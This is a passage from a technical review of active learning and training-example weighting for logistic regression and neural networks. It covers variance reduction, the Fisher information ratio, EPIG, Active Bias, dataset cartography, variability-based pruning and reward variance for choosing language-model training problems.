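These figures assume that the MAP estimate does not move. Refitting the model after each possible label, and weighting the results by the labels' predicted probabilities, gives expected falls in total variance of about 0.0080 for x = 2 and 0.0066 for each of the other two inputs, so x = 2 is still the best choice. However, the change in variance depends strongly on which label x = 2 has. If the label is 1, the total variance falls from 0.091 to 0.076. If the label is 0, which has a predicted probability of 12%, the total rises to 0.142. An unlikely label makes the fitted sigmoid less steep, so the predictions at the outer points move closer to 0.5, where uncertainty about the logit has more effect.

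The rules differ more on outliers. Suppose each input also has the second feature from earlier, which is zero in all the labelled examples. For an input on the boundary with a second feature of 2, the first-order formula gives a variance of 0.289, seven times the variance at x = 0. Labelling that input would reduce the variance at the three ordinary pool points by only 0.0038, less than half the reduction from labelling x = 2.

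Summing over the pool only partly protects against outliers, because the outlier is itself in the pool. Labelling it would reduce its own variance by 0.155, which far outweighs everything else. Labelling x = 2 becomes the better choice only when the pool contains 33 copies of each ordinary point, or about a hundred ordinary examples in total. The linearisation makes this worse by overstating the outlier's variance. A learner can avoid the problem by summing the variance over a separate set of typical inputs. Cohn does something similar by drawing reference points from the distribution of inputs that the network will receive.

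### Schein and Ungar's algorithm

Schein and Ungar's A-optimality algorithm refits the model instead of assuming that the weights stay fixed. *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (Yang and Loog, 2016) describes how it scores a candidate. For each possible label, the learner adds the candidate to the training set with that label, retrains the model, computes and inverts the new information matrix, and sums the prediction variances over the pool. It then averages these sums, weighting each by the current model's probability for that label. The learner requests a label for the candidate with the lowest average.

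With a thousand candidates and two classes, the learner has to retrain 2,000 times to choose one example. The matrix also grows with the number of classes, and inverting it takes about a thousand times as long with ten times as many weights.

The method looks only one label ahead. A learner could instead plan a sequence of queries, because a label that is worth little alone might be valuable in combination with others. Cohn tried this and found no measurable improvement on average over choosing one query at a time.

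### The Fisher information ratio

Yang and Loog trace a related criterion to Zhang and Oles, who proposed it in 2000. It compares the information that the labelled examples provide about the weights with the information matrix of the pool. Leaving out constant factors and the penalty in the pool's matrix, the Fisher information ratio is

trace(S · Σ q(1 − q)zz') = Σ q(1 − q) z'Sz

where the sums run over the pool. A-optimality sums q²(1 − q)² times the logit variance, and this ratio has one factor of q(1 − q) fewer. The same factor separates prediction variance from information gain. It appears here because the ratio approximates the extra log error caused by uncertainty about the weights, whereas A-optimality concerns squared error.

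Measuring log error increases the advantage of examples away from the boundary. In the four-point example, the ratio starts at 0.66. With the MAP estimate fixed, a label at x = 2 reduces it by 0.071, one at x = 0.85 by 0.052 and one at x = 0 by 0.039. The best label's reduction is almost twice that of a label on the boundary, compared with 20% more under A-optimality.

For logistic regression, *FIRAL* (2024) proves that the ratio bounds the excess risk both above and below for any number of classes, provided that the inputs do not have heavy tails. Excess risk is the expected error above that of the best possible weights, and it is therefore low exactly when the ratio is low. *A Scalable Algorithm for Active Learning* (2024) adapts the resulting selection method to larger problems. With d features and C classes, the information matrices have d(C − 1) rows, or 4,500 for 500 features and ten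 classes.

Like the optimal designs described earlier, the ratio depends on probabilities that the learner does not yet know well. In linear regression, the information matrix does not depend on the weights, so an experimenter can plan all the measurements in advance. *Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2015) handles logistic regression in two stages. The learner estimates rough weights from an initial sample, then uses them to decide what to label next. If the weights and features are bounded and the data vary in every direction, the method reaches the optimal rate of convergence as long as the initial sample grows faster than the number of features.

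Selecting several examples at once is harder. *Asymptotic Analysis of Objectives based on Fisher Information in Active Learning* (2016) notes that finding the best batch in a pool is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. It also proves that a simulated version of the ratio has diminishing returns, which usually justifies building a batch one example at a time.

The version that Yang and Loog tested differs from the sum above in an important way. Instead of S, their formula uses the inverse of the information from the candidate alone, plus the penalty. With penalty strength λ and the pool's information matrix written as J, minimising it amounts to choosing the candidate with the largest value of

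x'Jx / (‖x‖² + λ/(p(1 − p)))

Yang and Loog set λ to 0.01, so the second term in the denominator is usually negligible. Without that term, the score depends on the direction of x but not on its length. The labelled examples affect the score only through the predicted probabilities, so it does not directly account for how many labels the learner has already collected in that direction. Yang and Loog's results for this method are therefore weak evidence about the ratio that *FIRAL* analyses.

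### Gaining information about predictions

A learner can also measure a label's benefit to other predictions in units of information, using one of MacKay's three criteria, the mean marginal information gain. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) describes this criterion as using a Gaussian approximation to the posterior and averaging the information gained about the predictions at a fixed set of inputs. If the prediction of interest is a Gaussian logit, the gain at one input is half the log of the ratio of the logit's variance before the label to its variance after.

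MacKay found that the estimated gain had ridges of high values hundreds of units from the data, far from the predictions of interest. The two-feature example reproduces this effect. Suppose the two inputs of interest are on the boundary, with second features of 1 and −1. Labelling a boundary input gives an average gain of 0.09 nats if its second feature is 1, 0.45 nats if it is 10, and 0.48 nats if it is 300. Away from the boundary, p(1 − p) decays exponentially and the gain disappears, so the high values form a narrow ridge that extends outwards indefinitely.

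These distant labels look valuable because the model assumes a perfectly flat boundary. If the boundary is flat, a label hundreds of units away is excellent evidence about its angle, because a small change in angle moves the boundary a long way at that distance. Real data rarely support such an extrapolation. The ridges are a clear case of the weakness MacKay suspected, a wrong model class.

The Gaussian formula also overestimates how much a label reveals. For the input at 300, it gives 5 nats of information about the weights, but a yes-or-no label can provide at most 0.69 nats. Labeling an input that far away would reveal little more than the sign of the second weight. Learning the sign would reduce that weight's variance from 1 to 0.36, whereas the formula gives a variance near zero. A reduction to 0.36 is still large for one label, so a more accurate calculation would lower the ridge without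 removing it.

Bickford Smith and colleagues criticise information gain about the parameters for a related reason. It doesn't depend on which inputs the model will have to predict, so it can favour examples irrelevant to the task. Their extreme case is a Gaussian process whose predictions matter only for inputs between 0 and 1. A learner labels inputs at M, 2M, 3M, ..., M². As M grows, the information gained about the function tends to infinity, while the information gained about the prediction at any input between 0 and 1 tends to zero.

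Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. Let y be the candidate's label and y* the label of an input x* drawn at random from the inputs that matter. Then

EPIG(x) = average over x* of I(y; y*)

where I(y; y*) is the mutual information between the two labels, the expected fall in the entropy of one when the learner sees the other. Up to a constant, EPIG equals minus the log error that the learner expects to have after receiving the candidate's label, so maximising it minimises the expected error. Unlike the methods that retrain for every possible label, EPIG requires no retraining, because the learner can estimate the joint probabilities of y and y* from one set of sampled parameter values. The work grows with the number of samples multiplied by the number of target inputs, while ordinary information gain for a classifier needs only the samples.

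In logistic regression with small logit variances, EPIG is closely related to the Fisher information ratio. If two labels are only weakly dependent, their mutual information is about half their squared covariance divided by the product of their variances. To first order, the covariance is p(1 − p)q(1 − q)c, so

I(y; y*) ≈ ½ p(1 − p) q(1 − q) c²

When p(1 − p)v is negligible compared with 1, this is the fall in that target's contribution to the ratio, apart from the factor of ½. The two criteria should then rank candidates almost identically if the targets come from the pool.

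Bickford Smith and colleagues varied the pool size from 100 to 100,000 in an experiment with two-dimensional inputs. Ordinary information gain performed worse as the pool grew, because larger pools contain more extreme inputs for it to choose. With 100,000 inputs, it performed much worse than random choice, while EPIG performed well. EPIG also matched or beat ordinary information gain on three standard datasets (telescope readings, satellite images and speech), with both random forests and neural networks.

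EPIG's biggest advantage on handwritten digits came when the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG performed about as well when the learner didn't know the right target distribution and drew its targets from the pool.

None of these experiments used logistic regression, where the advantage could be smaller. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that in linear models, reducing uncertainty about either the parameters or the predictions usually reduces uncertainty about the other. But the two-feature example shows that this can fail when a feature is rare. Someone with a carefully selected pool has less reason to switch to EPIG than someone with a large collection of text or images from the web.

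### Schein and Ungar's experiments

Schein and Ungar (2007) compared variance reduction with several methods that need less computation, using logistic regression on ten datasets. The learner started with 20 labelled examples and chose one of ten random candidates at each step. They could run variance reduction on only eight of the datasets. It was significantly better than random choice on four of those and never significantly worse, a safer record than any of the other methods had. But the computation was a serious obstacle, with one dataset taking three weeks on ten machines.

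The methods that need less computation had mixed results. Margin was one of the two most promising, but both margin and entropy failed on a dataset that Schein and Ungar built to include an inherently ambiguous region. Labels in that region are close to random, so the failure fits MacKay's objection that such rules keep sampling where the boundary is already well determined.

Considering ten random candidates at each step instead of the whole pool saves time, but it also limits which examples the learner can choose. An extreme outlier that makes up one ten-thousandth of the pool has only a 0.1% chance of being among the candidates at any step. The good safety record may therefore come partly from the random draw, not just from variance reduction, and a learner that searches the whole pool could do worse.

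### Yang and Loog's comparison

Yang and Loog let the learner search the entire pool. They compared nine methods against random choice on 44 real two-class datasets. The learner began with one labelled example from each class, then chose one example at a time. The main measure was the area under the curve of test accuracy against the number of labels, averaged over 20 repetitions.

The table shows five of the nine methods. A lower rank is better, and the times are averages over eight of the datasets. Expected error reduction, like Schein and Ungar's algorithm, retrains the model for every possible label, but it chooses the example that gives the lowest expected log error over the pool.

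| Method | Average rank out of ten | Mean area | Datasets significantly better / worse than random | Seconds to choose 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 3.89 | 0.810 | 33 / 4 | 0.19 |
| Expected error reduction | 4.36 | 0.809 | 32 / 9 | 179 |
| Schein and Ungar's variance reduction | 4.84 | 0.806 | 32 / 9 | 511 |
| Expected gradient length | 5.09 | 0.804 | 25 / 14 | 0.17 |
| Fisher information ratio | 5.36 | 0.801 | 29 / 12 | 115 |
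| Random choice | 6.86 | 0.796 | – | 0.007 |

Entropy, one of the oldest and simplest methods, had the best average rank and the fewest losses to random choice. It was also more than 2,500 times as fast as variance reduction, which took half an hour to choose 40 examples from a dataset of handwritten 3s and 5s with 784 features. The differences in accuracy were small, though. Compared with random choice, the mean area was 0.014 higher for entropy and 0.010 higher for variance reduction.

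Of these methods, expected gradient length is the closest to the highest-variance rule, especially at the start, when S is still close to the prior covariance. It did worse than random choice on 14 datasets, while variance reduction did worse on nine. This suggests that the effect on other examples matters, but the evidence is indirect because expected gradient length matches prediction variance less closely as labels accumulate. The highest-variance rule could do better if tested directly.

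Entropy did not lead on every problem. Variance reduction was clearly better on all three pairs of handwritten digits, with areas of 0.903, 0.909 and 0.917 against 0.884, 0.891 and 0.904. It also started better on an artificial problem with two round clusters, where entropy was the worst method for the first label. Entropy chose points between the clusters, while both variance methods chose points along lines through the cluster centres, parallel to the boundary. Yang and Loog say that choosing points along these lines gives more stable estimates. These choices also fit the four-point example, where the most useful point to label is some distance from the boundary.

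The results were very different on 80 classification tasks built from ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 features each. (The set of 44 counts these tasks as a single dataset.) Variance reduction was significantly worse than random choice on 64 tasks and better on 13. The Fisher information ratio was worse on 37 and better on 35. Entropy was the only method with a better average rank than random choice, and it was significantly better on 58 tasks and worse on 15.

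### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement is partly about terms. Margin and entropy are the same rule when there are two classes, so the method that did best in Yang and Loog's comparison is also one of the two that Schein and Ungar found most promising among those that need little computation. Schein and Ungar's datasets include problems with more than two classes, where margin and entropy can choose different examples. The ambiguous region was also a deliberate test of a known weakness, and ordinary datasets may contain few cases as severe.

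The studies conflict on whether variance reduction is safe. Schein and Ungar found no significant losses to random choice in eight datasets, whereas Yang and Loog found nine in 44, as well as the 64 among the ImageNet tasks. The number of starting labels is a likely reason. Variance reduction depends on a covariance matrix and predicted probabilities, and estimates of both are very rough after two labels, especially with 1,000 features. In Cohn's robot-arm experiment, variance reduction also beat random exploration only after a number of queries. He suggested exploring at random until the variance estimates become reliable.

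The weak penalty probably made this worse. Yang and Loog's λ of 0.01 corresponds to a prior variance of 100, at which the Gaussian approximation was badly wrong in the four-point example. The labelled examples are also usually separable when there are more features than labels. Many logit variances will then be too large for the first-order formula. Entropy avoids these errors because it depends only on the MAP estimate.

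Another possible cause is the formula for the information matrix. Yang and Loog's version divides the labelled examples' contribution by the number of labels but adds the penalty in full, whereas their training loss sums over the examples without dividing. If their code follows the printed formula, then with 40 labels it gives the prior 40 times too much influence relative to the data. Variance reduction would then need more labels before its scores reflected which directions the labels had already determined.

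Variance reduction can also fail for reasons other than poor variance estimates. Yang and Loog tested methods on an artificial dataset with two large clusters in the middle and smaller ones towards the corners. If both starting labels come from the middle, the first decision boundary can be completely wrong. Most methods, including entropy and variance reduction, then kept choosing examples from the middle, and random choice did far better. The only method to beat random choice chooses the example whose less favourable label would raise the training loss the least, which led it to explore the corners.

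### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons are larger, but they have not settled which method is best. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) examines why earlier surveys contradict one another. Three surveys had found that uncertainty-based methods perform best, but each recommended a different one, and two others had found that other kinds of method perform better. Gonsior and colleagues ran about 4.6 million combinations of dataset, starting labels, batch size, classifier and selection method. They conclude that two studies with different set-ups will agree only by chance. Even different implementations of the same method can give different results.

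This makes it less surprising that Schein and Ungar's findings conflict with Yang and Loog's, because the two studies differ in their starting labels, number of candidates and datasets. It does not show which study is right about variance reduction. None of the 28 implementations that Gonsior and colleagues tested uses variance reduction, and the classifiers were neural networks, support vector machines and random forests.

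Two studies from November 2026 reach different conclusions about simple methods. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many ways of representing a model's uncertainty. On two tabular datasets, none beat plain margin sampling, and most did not beat random choice. *k-Volume* (2026) tested several classifiers on tabular data, including multiclass logistic regression, starting with ten labels and adding ten at a time up to 500. One version of its new selection rule strongly outperformed entropy, random choice and two methods that aim for varied or typical examples. *k-Volume* did not test variance reduction.

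Computing time alone no longer justifies leaving variance reduction out of such benchmarks. Gonsior and colleagues allowed each selection method five minutes per round, reasoning that annotators will wait about as long as a coffee break. In Yang and Loog's slowest case, on newsgroup messages with 500 features, Schein and Ungar's algorithm took about 52 seconds per label on a single computer. The rank-one formula avoids the retraining and would be much faster.

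## Weighting examples that already have labels

When every training example already has a label, a score can only change how much each example counts in training. Chang and colleagues proposed prediction variance for this purpose because the two usual choices, favouring hard examples and favouring easy ones, each fail on some data.

### What hard and easy weighting do to a model

Let p be the probability that the model gives to an example's own label. In logistic regression, the gradient of that example's loss has length (1 − p)‖x‖, so hard examples move the weights most. This is why favouring them speeds up training but also makes wrong labels so damaging. Chang and colleagues use two baselines, which multiply each example's loss by 1 − p̄ (hard weighting) or by p̄ (easy weighting), where p̄ is the average of p over training so far.

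Both baselines also change the model's predictions. Suppose the training set contains 100 near-identical emails, 80 labeled spam and 20 labeled legitimate, and the model gives all of them a spam probability of 0.8. Ignoring smoothing constants, hard weighting gives each spam email a weight of 0.2 and each legitimate one a weight of 0.8. Both groups then have a total weight of 16, so retraining moves the prediction to 0.5. Easy weighting gives totals of 64 and 4, which moves the prediction to 0.94. This is closer to the truth if the 20 legitimate labels are mistakes, but if a fifth of such emails really are legitimate, the original prediction of 0.8 was correct.

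In his 1992 work on data selection, MacKay warns against selecting data by their labels. In the email example, hard and easy weights depend on the label, so they change the proportions of spam and legitimate mail that the model learns from. With two classes, prediction variance does not depend on the label, so it gives all 100 emails the same weight and leaves the prediction at 0.8.

With more than two classes, the variance of the labelled class's probability depends on which class that is. Take an example with class probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, and independent errors of variance 1 in the logits. To first order, the standard deviation is 0.35 if the label is the first class and 0.012 if it is the third. The low weight on the third label protects the model if the label is an annotator's mistake, but if the label is correct, it reduces the influence of an example that could have corrected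 the model.

### The Active Bias algorithm

Training starts with burn-in epochs (passes through the data) in which all examples count equally. Burn-in lasts until performance on validation data starts to level off. Without it, training might emphasise outliers that happen to lie near a poor initial decision boundary.

Each time an example appears in a batch, the algorithm stores the probability that the network assigns to the example's label. Training already computes this probability, so storing it requires no extra passes through the network. To exclude unstable values from early in training, the algorithm discards a new probability if it differs from the example's running average by more than twice the median of such differences.

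If V is the variance of an example's n stored probabilities, its score is

s = √(V + V²/(n − 1))

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty about V itself. The idea comes from bandit problems, where a learner tries options whose value is still uncertain. As printed, the bonus is tiny. With 11 stored values and a standard deviation of 0.2, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.2004, whereas adding one standard error to V would raise it to 0.24.

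The algorithm then adds a smoothing constant, equal to the average score, to each example's score. It uses the result either as a sampling probability or, after rescaling to an average of one, as a loss weight. An example whose probability never changes still gets a weight of about 0.5, and one with three times the average score gets a weight of 2. The weights are based on the standard deviation rather than the variance, which also keeps them moderate.

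### Variance over training steps and posterior variance

The formula g'Sg uses the posterior covariance S, which is impractical to compute in full for a large network. Chang and colleagues use the variance of the stored probabilities instead. They argue that after burn-in, the parameters at successive training steps are approximately samples from the posterior, citing Mandt, Hoffman and Blei's *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016).

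That analysis concerns stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate (the factor that sets the step size). The parameters first move towards the optimum and then wander around it, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Mandt and colleagues assume that the gradient noise is Gaussian with a constant covariance, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss is quadratic near the optimum. The parameters then settle into a Gaussian distribution around the optimum, whose covariance Σ satisfies

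ΣH + HΣ = (ε/B) C

Here ε is the learning rate, B the batch size, H the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss per example, and C the covariance of the gradient from a single example. The posterior covariance for N examples is S = H⁻¹/N, which doesn't depend on ε or B. Doubling the learning rate therefore doubles the variance over training steps but leaves the posterior unchanged. This doubling doesn't affect the example weights, because the algorithm rescales them, but a difference in shape between the posterior and the distribution over training steps does.

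For logistic regression, the equation has a simple solution if labels occur with the predicted probabilities and the pull of the prior on the average gradient is negligible. C is then H minus the prior's contribution, and

Σ = (ε/2B)(I − S/s₀)

where s₀ is the prior variance. Multiplying by H on either side gives (ε/2B)C, so the two products add up to the right-hand side above. The variance of an example's logit over training steps is therefore proportional to ‖x‖² − v/s₀. For feature vectors of equal length, it falls as the posterior logit variance v rises, the opposite of what the argument needs.

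This happens because a batch's gradient noise moves a weight only if the batch contains examples that use the corresponding feature. The weight of a rare feature therefore moves little during training, even though the data leave its value uncertain. In the earlier spam filter, 48 emails near the decision boundary contained both "free" and "winner". If we add one email near the boundary that contains only "free", its posterior logit variance is 0.46, compared with 0.08 for an email with both words. The variances over training steps have the opposite order, with a ratio of 0.54 to 1.92, so the algorithm gives the common kind of email more weight than the rare one.

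Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, show how to adjust ordinary training to bring its samples closer to the posterior. They prove that under their assumptions, multiplying each gradient by the matrix (2B/N)C⁻¹ gives samples from the exact posterior. *Active Bias* does not use this full matrix. The 2016 paper measures the effect of the adjustment by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior, which is zero for identical distributions. On a wine-quality dataset, the divergence was 18.7 for plain training, 14.0 with a diagonal matrix, which only rescales each parameter's step, and 0.7 with the full matrix. On protein data, the corresponding values were 1,000.9, 678.4 and 1.8.

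Its experiments also depart from the theory's assumption of a constant learning rate. Only the fully connected networks for handwritten digits used plain stochastic gradient descent at a constant rate. The others used a falling rate, momentum (which carries over part of each previous step) or Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each parameter. According to Mandt and colleagues, momentum changes only the scale of Σ. A falling rate shrinks the fluctuations as training proceeds, so earlier epochs contribute more to the stored variance.

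Predictions also change because the model is still learning. If an example's probability rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9, its standard deviation is 0.23, even though it never falls. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reported this drift on ImageNet. Variability rose first for easy examples and later for harder ones. The examples with the highest scores at epoch 60 had moved towards high confidence by epoch 90.

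Drift also matters for a question from a reviewer of the paper by Chang and colleagues, who asked why hard examples should have low variance when the probability the model assigns to a wrong label could fluctuate too. While that probability is near 0, the sigmoid is flat, so gradient noise barely changes it. But if a large network later memorises the label, the probability climbs to near 1, and this drift makes the variance large.

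The posterior interpretation has some support in neural networks. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous medium and conclude that, with reasonable settings, the parameters locally settle into a tempered posterior (one raised to a power), restricted by which regions training can reach. The restriction matters because parameter values that fit the data but that training never visits add nothing to the stored variance.

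### Threshold closeness

Chang and colleagues also tried a simpler weight, p̄(1 − p̄) plus a smoothing constant, which they call threshold closeness. The solution for Σ explains why this weight might behave much like the variance weight. Once the labels have determined the model's weights well, S/s₀ is small and Σ is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix. The standard deviation of a prediction over training steps is then proportional to p(1 − p)‖x‖, which is threshold closeness times the length of the feature vector.

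They justify the weight with a calculation for logistic regression. Let N_T be the average of p(1 − p) over the training set and d the number of parameters. Ignoring the prior and the smoothing constant, weights of p(1 − p)/N_T change the posterior precision to Σ p²(1 − p)²xx' / N_T, where Σ again means a sum over examples. The prediction variances then add up to N_T·d, so their average falls in proportion to 1/N as the number of training examples, N, grows.

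This is weak support for the weighting. With equal weights, the total is also at most d/4, so the average still falls at least as fast as d/(4N). The calculation also counts a label with a weight of 2 as two independent labels, although reweighting collects no new data. If the model is correct, equal weighting already gives the lowest variance that large samples allow. Any gain from weighting must come from another effect, such as reducing the influence of wrong labels or compensating for a model that fits badly.

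The same reviewer doubted that p(1 − p) measures closeness to a boundary when there are more than two classes. The formula compares the correct class with all the others combined. With ten classes, an example with a probability of 0.4 for the correct class and 0.067 for each of the others is well inside the correct region, but its score of 0.24 is close to the maximum. If the correct class and another class both have a probability of 0.2 and the rest have less, the example lies on a boundary but scores only 0.16.

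### Results on six datasets

The table gives test error in percent for the weighted versions. The digits and CIFAR are image datasets, and Question Type contains sentences. The task in CoNLL and OntoNotes is to find names in text, and the error for these two is 100 minus the F1 score. In the noisy digits, 10% of the training images have random labels.

| Data and model | Uniform | Hard | Easy | Variance | p(1 − p) |
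|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Noisy digits, convolutional network | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 62.48 | 63.10 | 60.88 | 60.61 | 61.02 |
| CIFAR-100, 27 layers | 34.04 | 34.55 | 33.65 | 33.69 | 33.64 |
| CIFAR-100, 63 layers | 30.70 | 31.57 | 29.92 | 30.02 | 30.16 |
| Question Type, convolutional network | 17.79 | 17.70 | 17.87 | 17.57 | 17.61 |
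| CoNLL 2003, convolutional network | 11.62 | 11.50 | 11.73 | 11.24 | 11.18 |
| OntoNotes 5.0, convolutional network | 17.80 | 17.65 | 18.40 | 17.82 | 17.51 |
| Digits, fully connected network | 2.85 | 2.17 | 3.08 | 2.68 | 2.34 |
| Digits, fully connected with distillation | 2.27 | 2.13 | 2.35 | 2.18 | 2.07 |

Hard weighting beats uniform training in six rows and easy weighting does in the other four, so choosing between them without knowing the data would often be a mistake. Variance weighting beats uniform training in nine rows, and threshold closeness does in all ten. Threshold closeness has lower error than variance weighting in five rows and higher error in four. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that the variance itself contributes much beyond p(1 − p).

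The gains vary a lot. On the noisy digits, variance weighting removes a quarter of the errors. On CIFAR-100 with a 27-layer network, it gains 0.35 points, about a tenth of what the deeper network gains.

Training error on the noisy digits shows that the large gain comes from memorising fewer wrong labels. A random label is correct one time in ten, so about 9% of the labels are wrong, and a model that learned none of them would have a training error of about 9%. The lowest training error was 9.01% with easy weighting, 7.93% with variance weighting, 6.21% with uniform training and 0.29% with hard weighting. The network therefore memorised nearly all the wrong labels under hard weighting but avoided memorising most of them under variance weighting.

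Changing the sampling probabilities instead of the losses gave similar but usually slightly smaller gains. Another baseline draws hard examples more often but scales down their losses to compensate, which leaves the objective unchanged. Its error stayed close to uniform sampling's (0.84% against 0.83% on the noisy digits), which suggests the other methods gain by changing the objective. Part of the gain could also come from smaller gradients, which act like a lower learning rate. Chang and colleagues doubt this explains everything, because their CIFAR runs already lower the learning rate aggressively.

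The table gives the best test error over all epochs of each run, averaged over repeated runs. Someone training a model for use could not choose the epoch by its test error. Averaged over the last ten epochs, the error on the noisy digits is 1.15% for uniform training, 0.84% for variance weighting and 0.80% for easy weighting. Variance weighting improves more on uniform training by this measure, but easy weighting has a lower error.

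Chang and colleagues also shrank the models for the three text datasets, because the original networks were too complex for their approach. The Question Type network, for example, reached 100% training accuracy within a few epochs, and in such cases the most uncertain examples are often outliers. For CoNLL and OntoNotes, they removed a layer, cut the filters from 300 to 100, added regularisation and froze the word vectors. These changes lowered F1 by one to two points, while the best weighting raised it by 0.44 points on CoNLL and 0.29 on OntoNotes. The original network with uniform training would probably have been the better choice on these two datasets.

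### Dataset cartography

*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) uses almost the same statistic to select examples instead of weighting them. For each example, it records the mean and standard deviation of the correct class's probability over the epochs of one training run, and calls these confidence and variability. Plotting one against the other gives a map with three regions. Easy examples have high confidence and low variability, hard examples have low confidence and low variability, and ambiguous examples have high variability. The paper also tests the confidence term from *Active Bias*, which made little difference, as its small size would suggest.

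They then retrained RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on the third of each dataset with the highest variability. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, this gave 78.7% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a random third and 79.7% for all the data. On a separately collected test set, it gave 87.6%, compared with 86.0% for all the data. On QNLI, a question-answering task, training on the high-variability third matched full training on ordinary test questions and beat it by 2.2 points on adversarial ones. Training on the lowest-confidence examples did nearly as well, with 77.9% on WinoGrande and 87.2% on the separately collected test set, so leaving out easy examples may account for much of the benefit.

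Training failed when the selection was too strict. The model performed at chance level when trained on the most variable 17% of WinoGrande or less, although random subsets still worked down to a few percent of the data. When easy examples replaced a tenth of the 17% subset, training succeeded and the model did better on the ordinary test than one trained on a random subset. The weights in *Active Bias* avoid this failure because even an example with no variance keeps about half the average weight.

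Confidence is a better guide than variability for finding wrong labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the WinoGrande labels, retrained the model, and fitted a simple classifier to detect the flipped examples. The classifier reached an F1 score of 100% using confidence alone and 70% using variability alone. Flipped examples moved mainly towards low confidence, and some also became more variable. A learner that keeps the most variable examples will therefore keep some mislabeled ones.

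Cartography has since been used to choose examples for human labelling as well. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) uses it to select images of digits from all three regions, not only the ambiguous one.

### Pruning by variability over training

Dataset pruning removes examples permanently so that later models train faster. *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023) computes the standard deviation of the correct class's probability within a sliding window of ten epochs, then averages it over the whole run. The window filters out slow drift. If a probability rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 over 300 epochs, its standard deviation is about 0.008 within a window, compared with 0.23 over the full run.

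On ImageNet, a Swin Transformer reached 79.54% accuracy after the least variable quarter of the images was removed, compared with 79.58% with all the data and 77.82% after random removal. Scoring images by a single standard deviation from the first few epochs, as in the paper's version of cartography, gave 75.05%, which is worse than random removal. This is good evidence that the period over which variance is measured matters as much as using variance as the score.

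Scoring requires a full training run, so pruning saves time only if other models are then trained on the smaller dataset. The selection carries over reasonably well to a different kind of network. ConvNeXt lost 0.13 points when trained on the images selected using a Swin Transformer.

Cho and colleagues tested the same score at higher pruning rates. The table compares its test accuracy, in percent, with that of random removal. Without pruning, accuracy is 95.30% on CIFAR-10, 78.91% on CIFAR-100 and 73.1% on ImageNet.

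| Share removed | CIFAR-10: variability / random | CIFAR-100: variability / random | ImageNet: variability / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95.49 / 94.39 | 77.67 / 75.15 | 70.9 / 72.2 |
| 50% | 95.35 / 93.20 | 74.23 / 71.68 | 68.3 / 70.3 |
| 70% | 91.78 / 90.47 | 64.30 / 64.86 | 63.5 / 66.7 |
| 80% | 83.32 / 88.28 | 55.01 / 59.23 | 59.1 / 62.5 |
| 90% | 59.67 / 83.74 | 34.57 / 45.09 | 49.0 / 52.3 |

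On CIFAR, keeping the most variable examples works well until more than half the data are removed, and then it fails badly. Throughout the ImageNet column, it does worse than random removal, which contradicts the results of He and colleagues. Cho and colleagues attribute this to training for only 90 epochs, which may be too few to reveal how each example behaves. That can't be the whole explanation, because He and colleagues also scored ImageNet with a ResNet-50 trained for 90 epochs, and a ConvNeXt trained on the images selected this way lost only 0.11 points. The two studies use different networks and training settings, and neither isolates the cause.

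Accuracy collapses at 90% pruning because the remaining examples cover too little of the data distribution. Cho and colleagues replaced the strict cut-off with random sampling that favours high scores but includes more easy examples as the pruning rate rises. With the same variability score, this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy at 90% pruning from 59.67% to 85.33%, slightly above the result for random removal.

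The DUAL score multiplies the windowed standard deviation by one minus the average probability of the correct class. This favours harder examples, whose variability has not yet peaked, so CIFAR needs a run of only 30 epochs instead of 200. Combined with the new sampling, DUAL reached 60.0% accuracy on ImageNet with 90% of the examples removed, compared with 52.3% for random removal. The extra factor depends on the label even with two classes, which is the kind of selection MacKay warned against. However, mislabelled examples still have low variability early in training. When 20% of CIFAR-100 labels were wrong, nearly all of the first 10% of examples that DUAL removed were mislabelled.

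Results from 2026 fit this pattern. *Data Pruning* (2026) finds that random removal beats all the scores it tests at the most extreme pruning levels, and suggests that very small training sets need a mixture of easy and hard examples. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) scores examples using labels guessed by a model. For every dataset and pruning level in its comparison, at least one score based on behaviour during training beats ranking by that model's confidence. The training-based scores it compares include a version of DUAL.

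### Reward variance in language models

Reward variance is a related score, now used to choose problems for training language models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times and receives a reward for each correct answer. If it succeeds with probability q and the reward is 0 or 1, the reward variance is q(1 − q). *VCRL* (2025) favours problems with high reward variance because both easy and hard problems have low variance. *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the model predict a problem's reward variance from a few earlier examples.

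This quantity resembles threshold closeness more than prediction variance. All the attempts use the same parameters, so their disagreement comes from random sampling of answers and is aleatoric. The quantity still identifies problems that the model can learn from, since attempts that all earn the same reward don't show which to imitate. In *MMR1* (2025), a problem's reward variance tends to fall once the model has made progress on it, and the sampler shifts to other problems.

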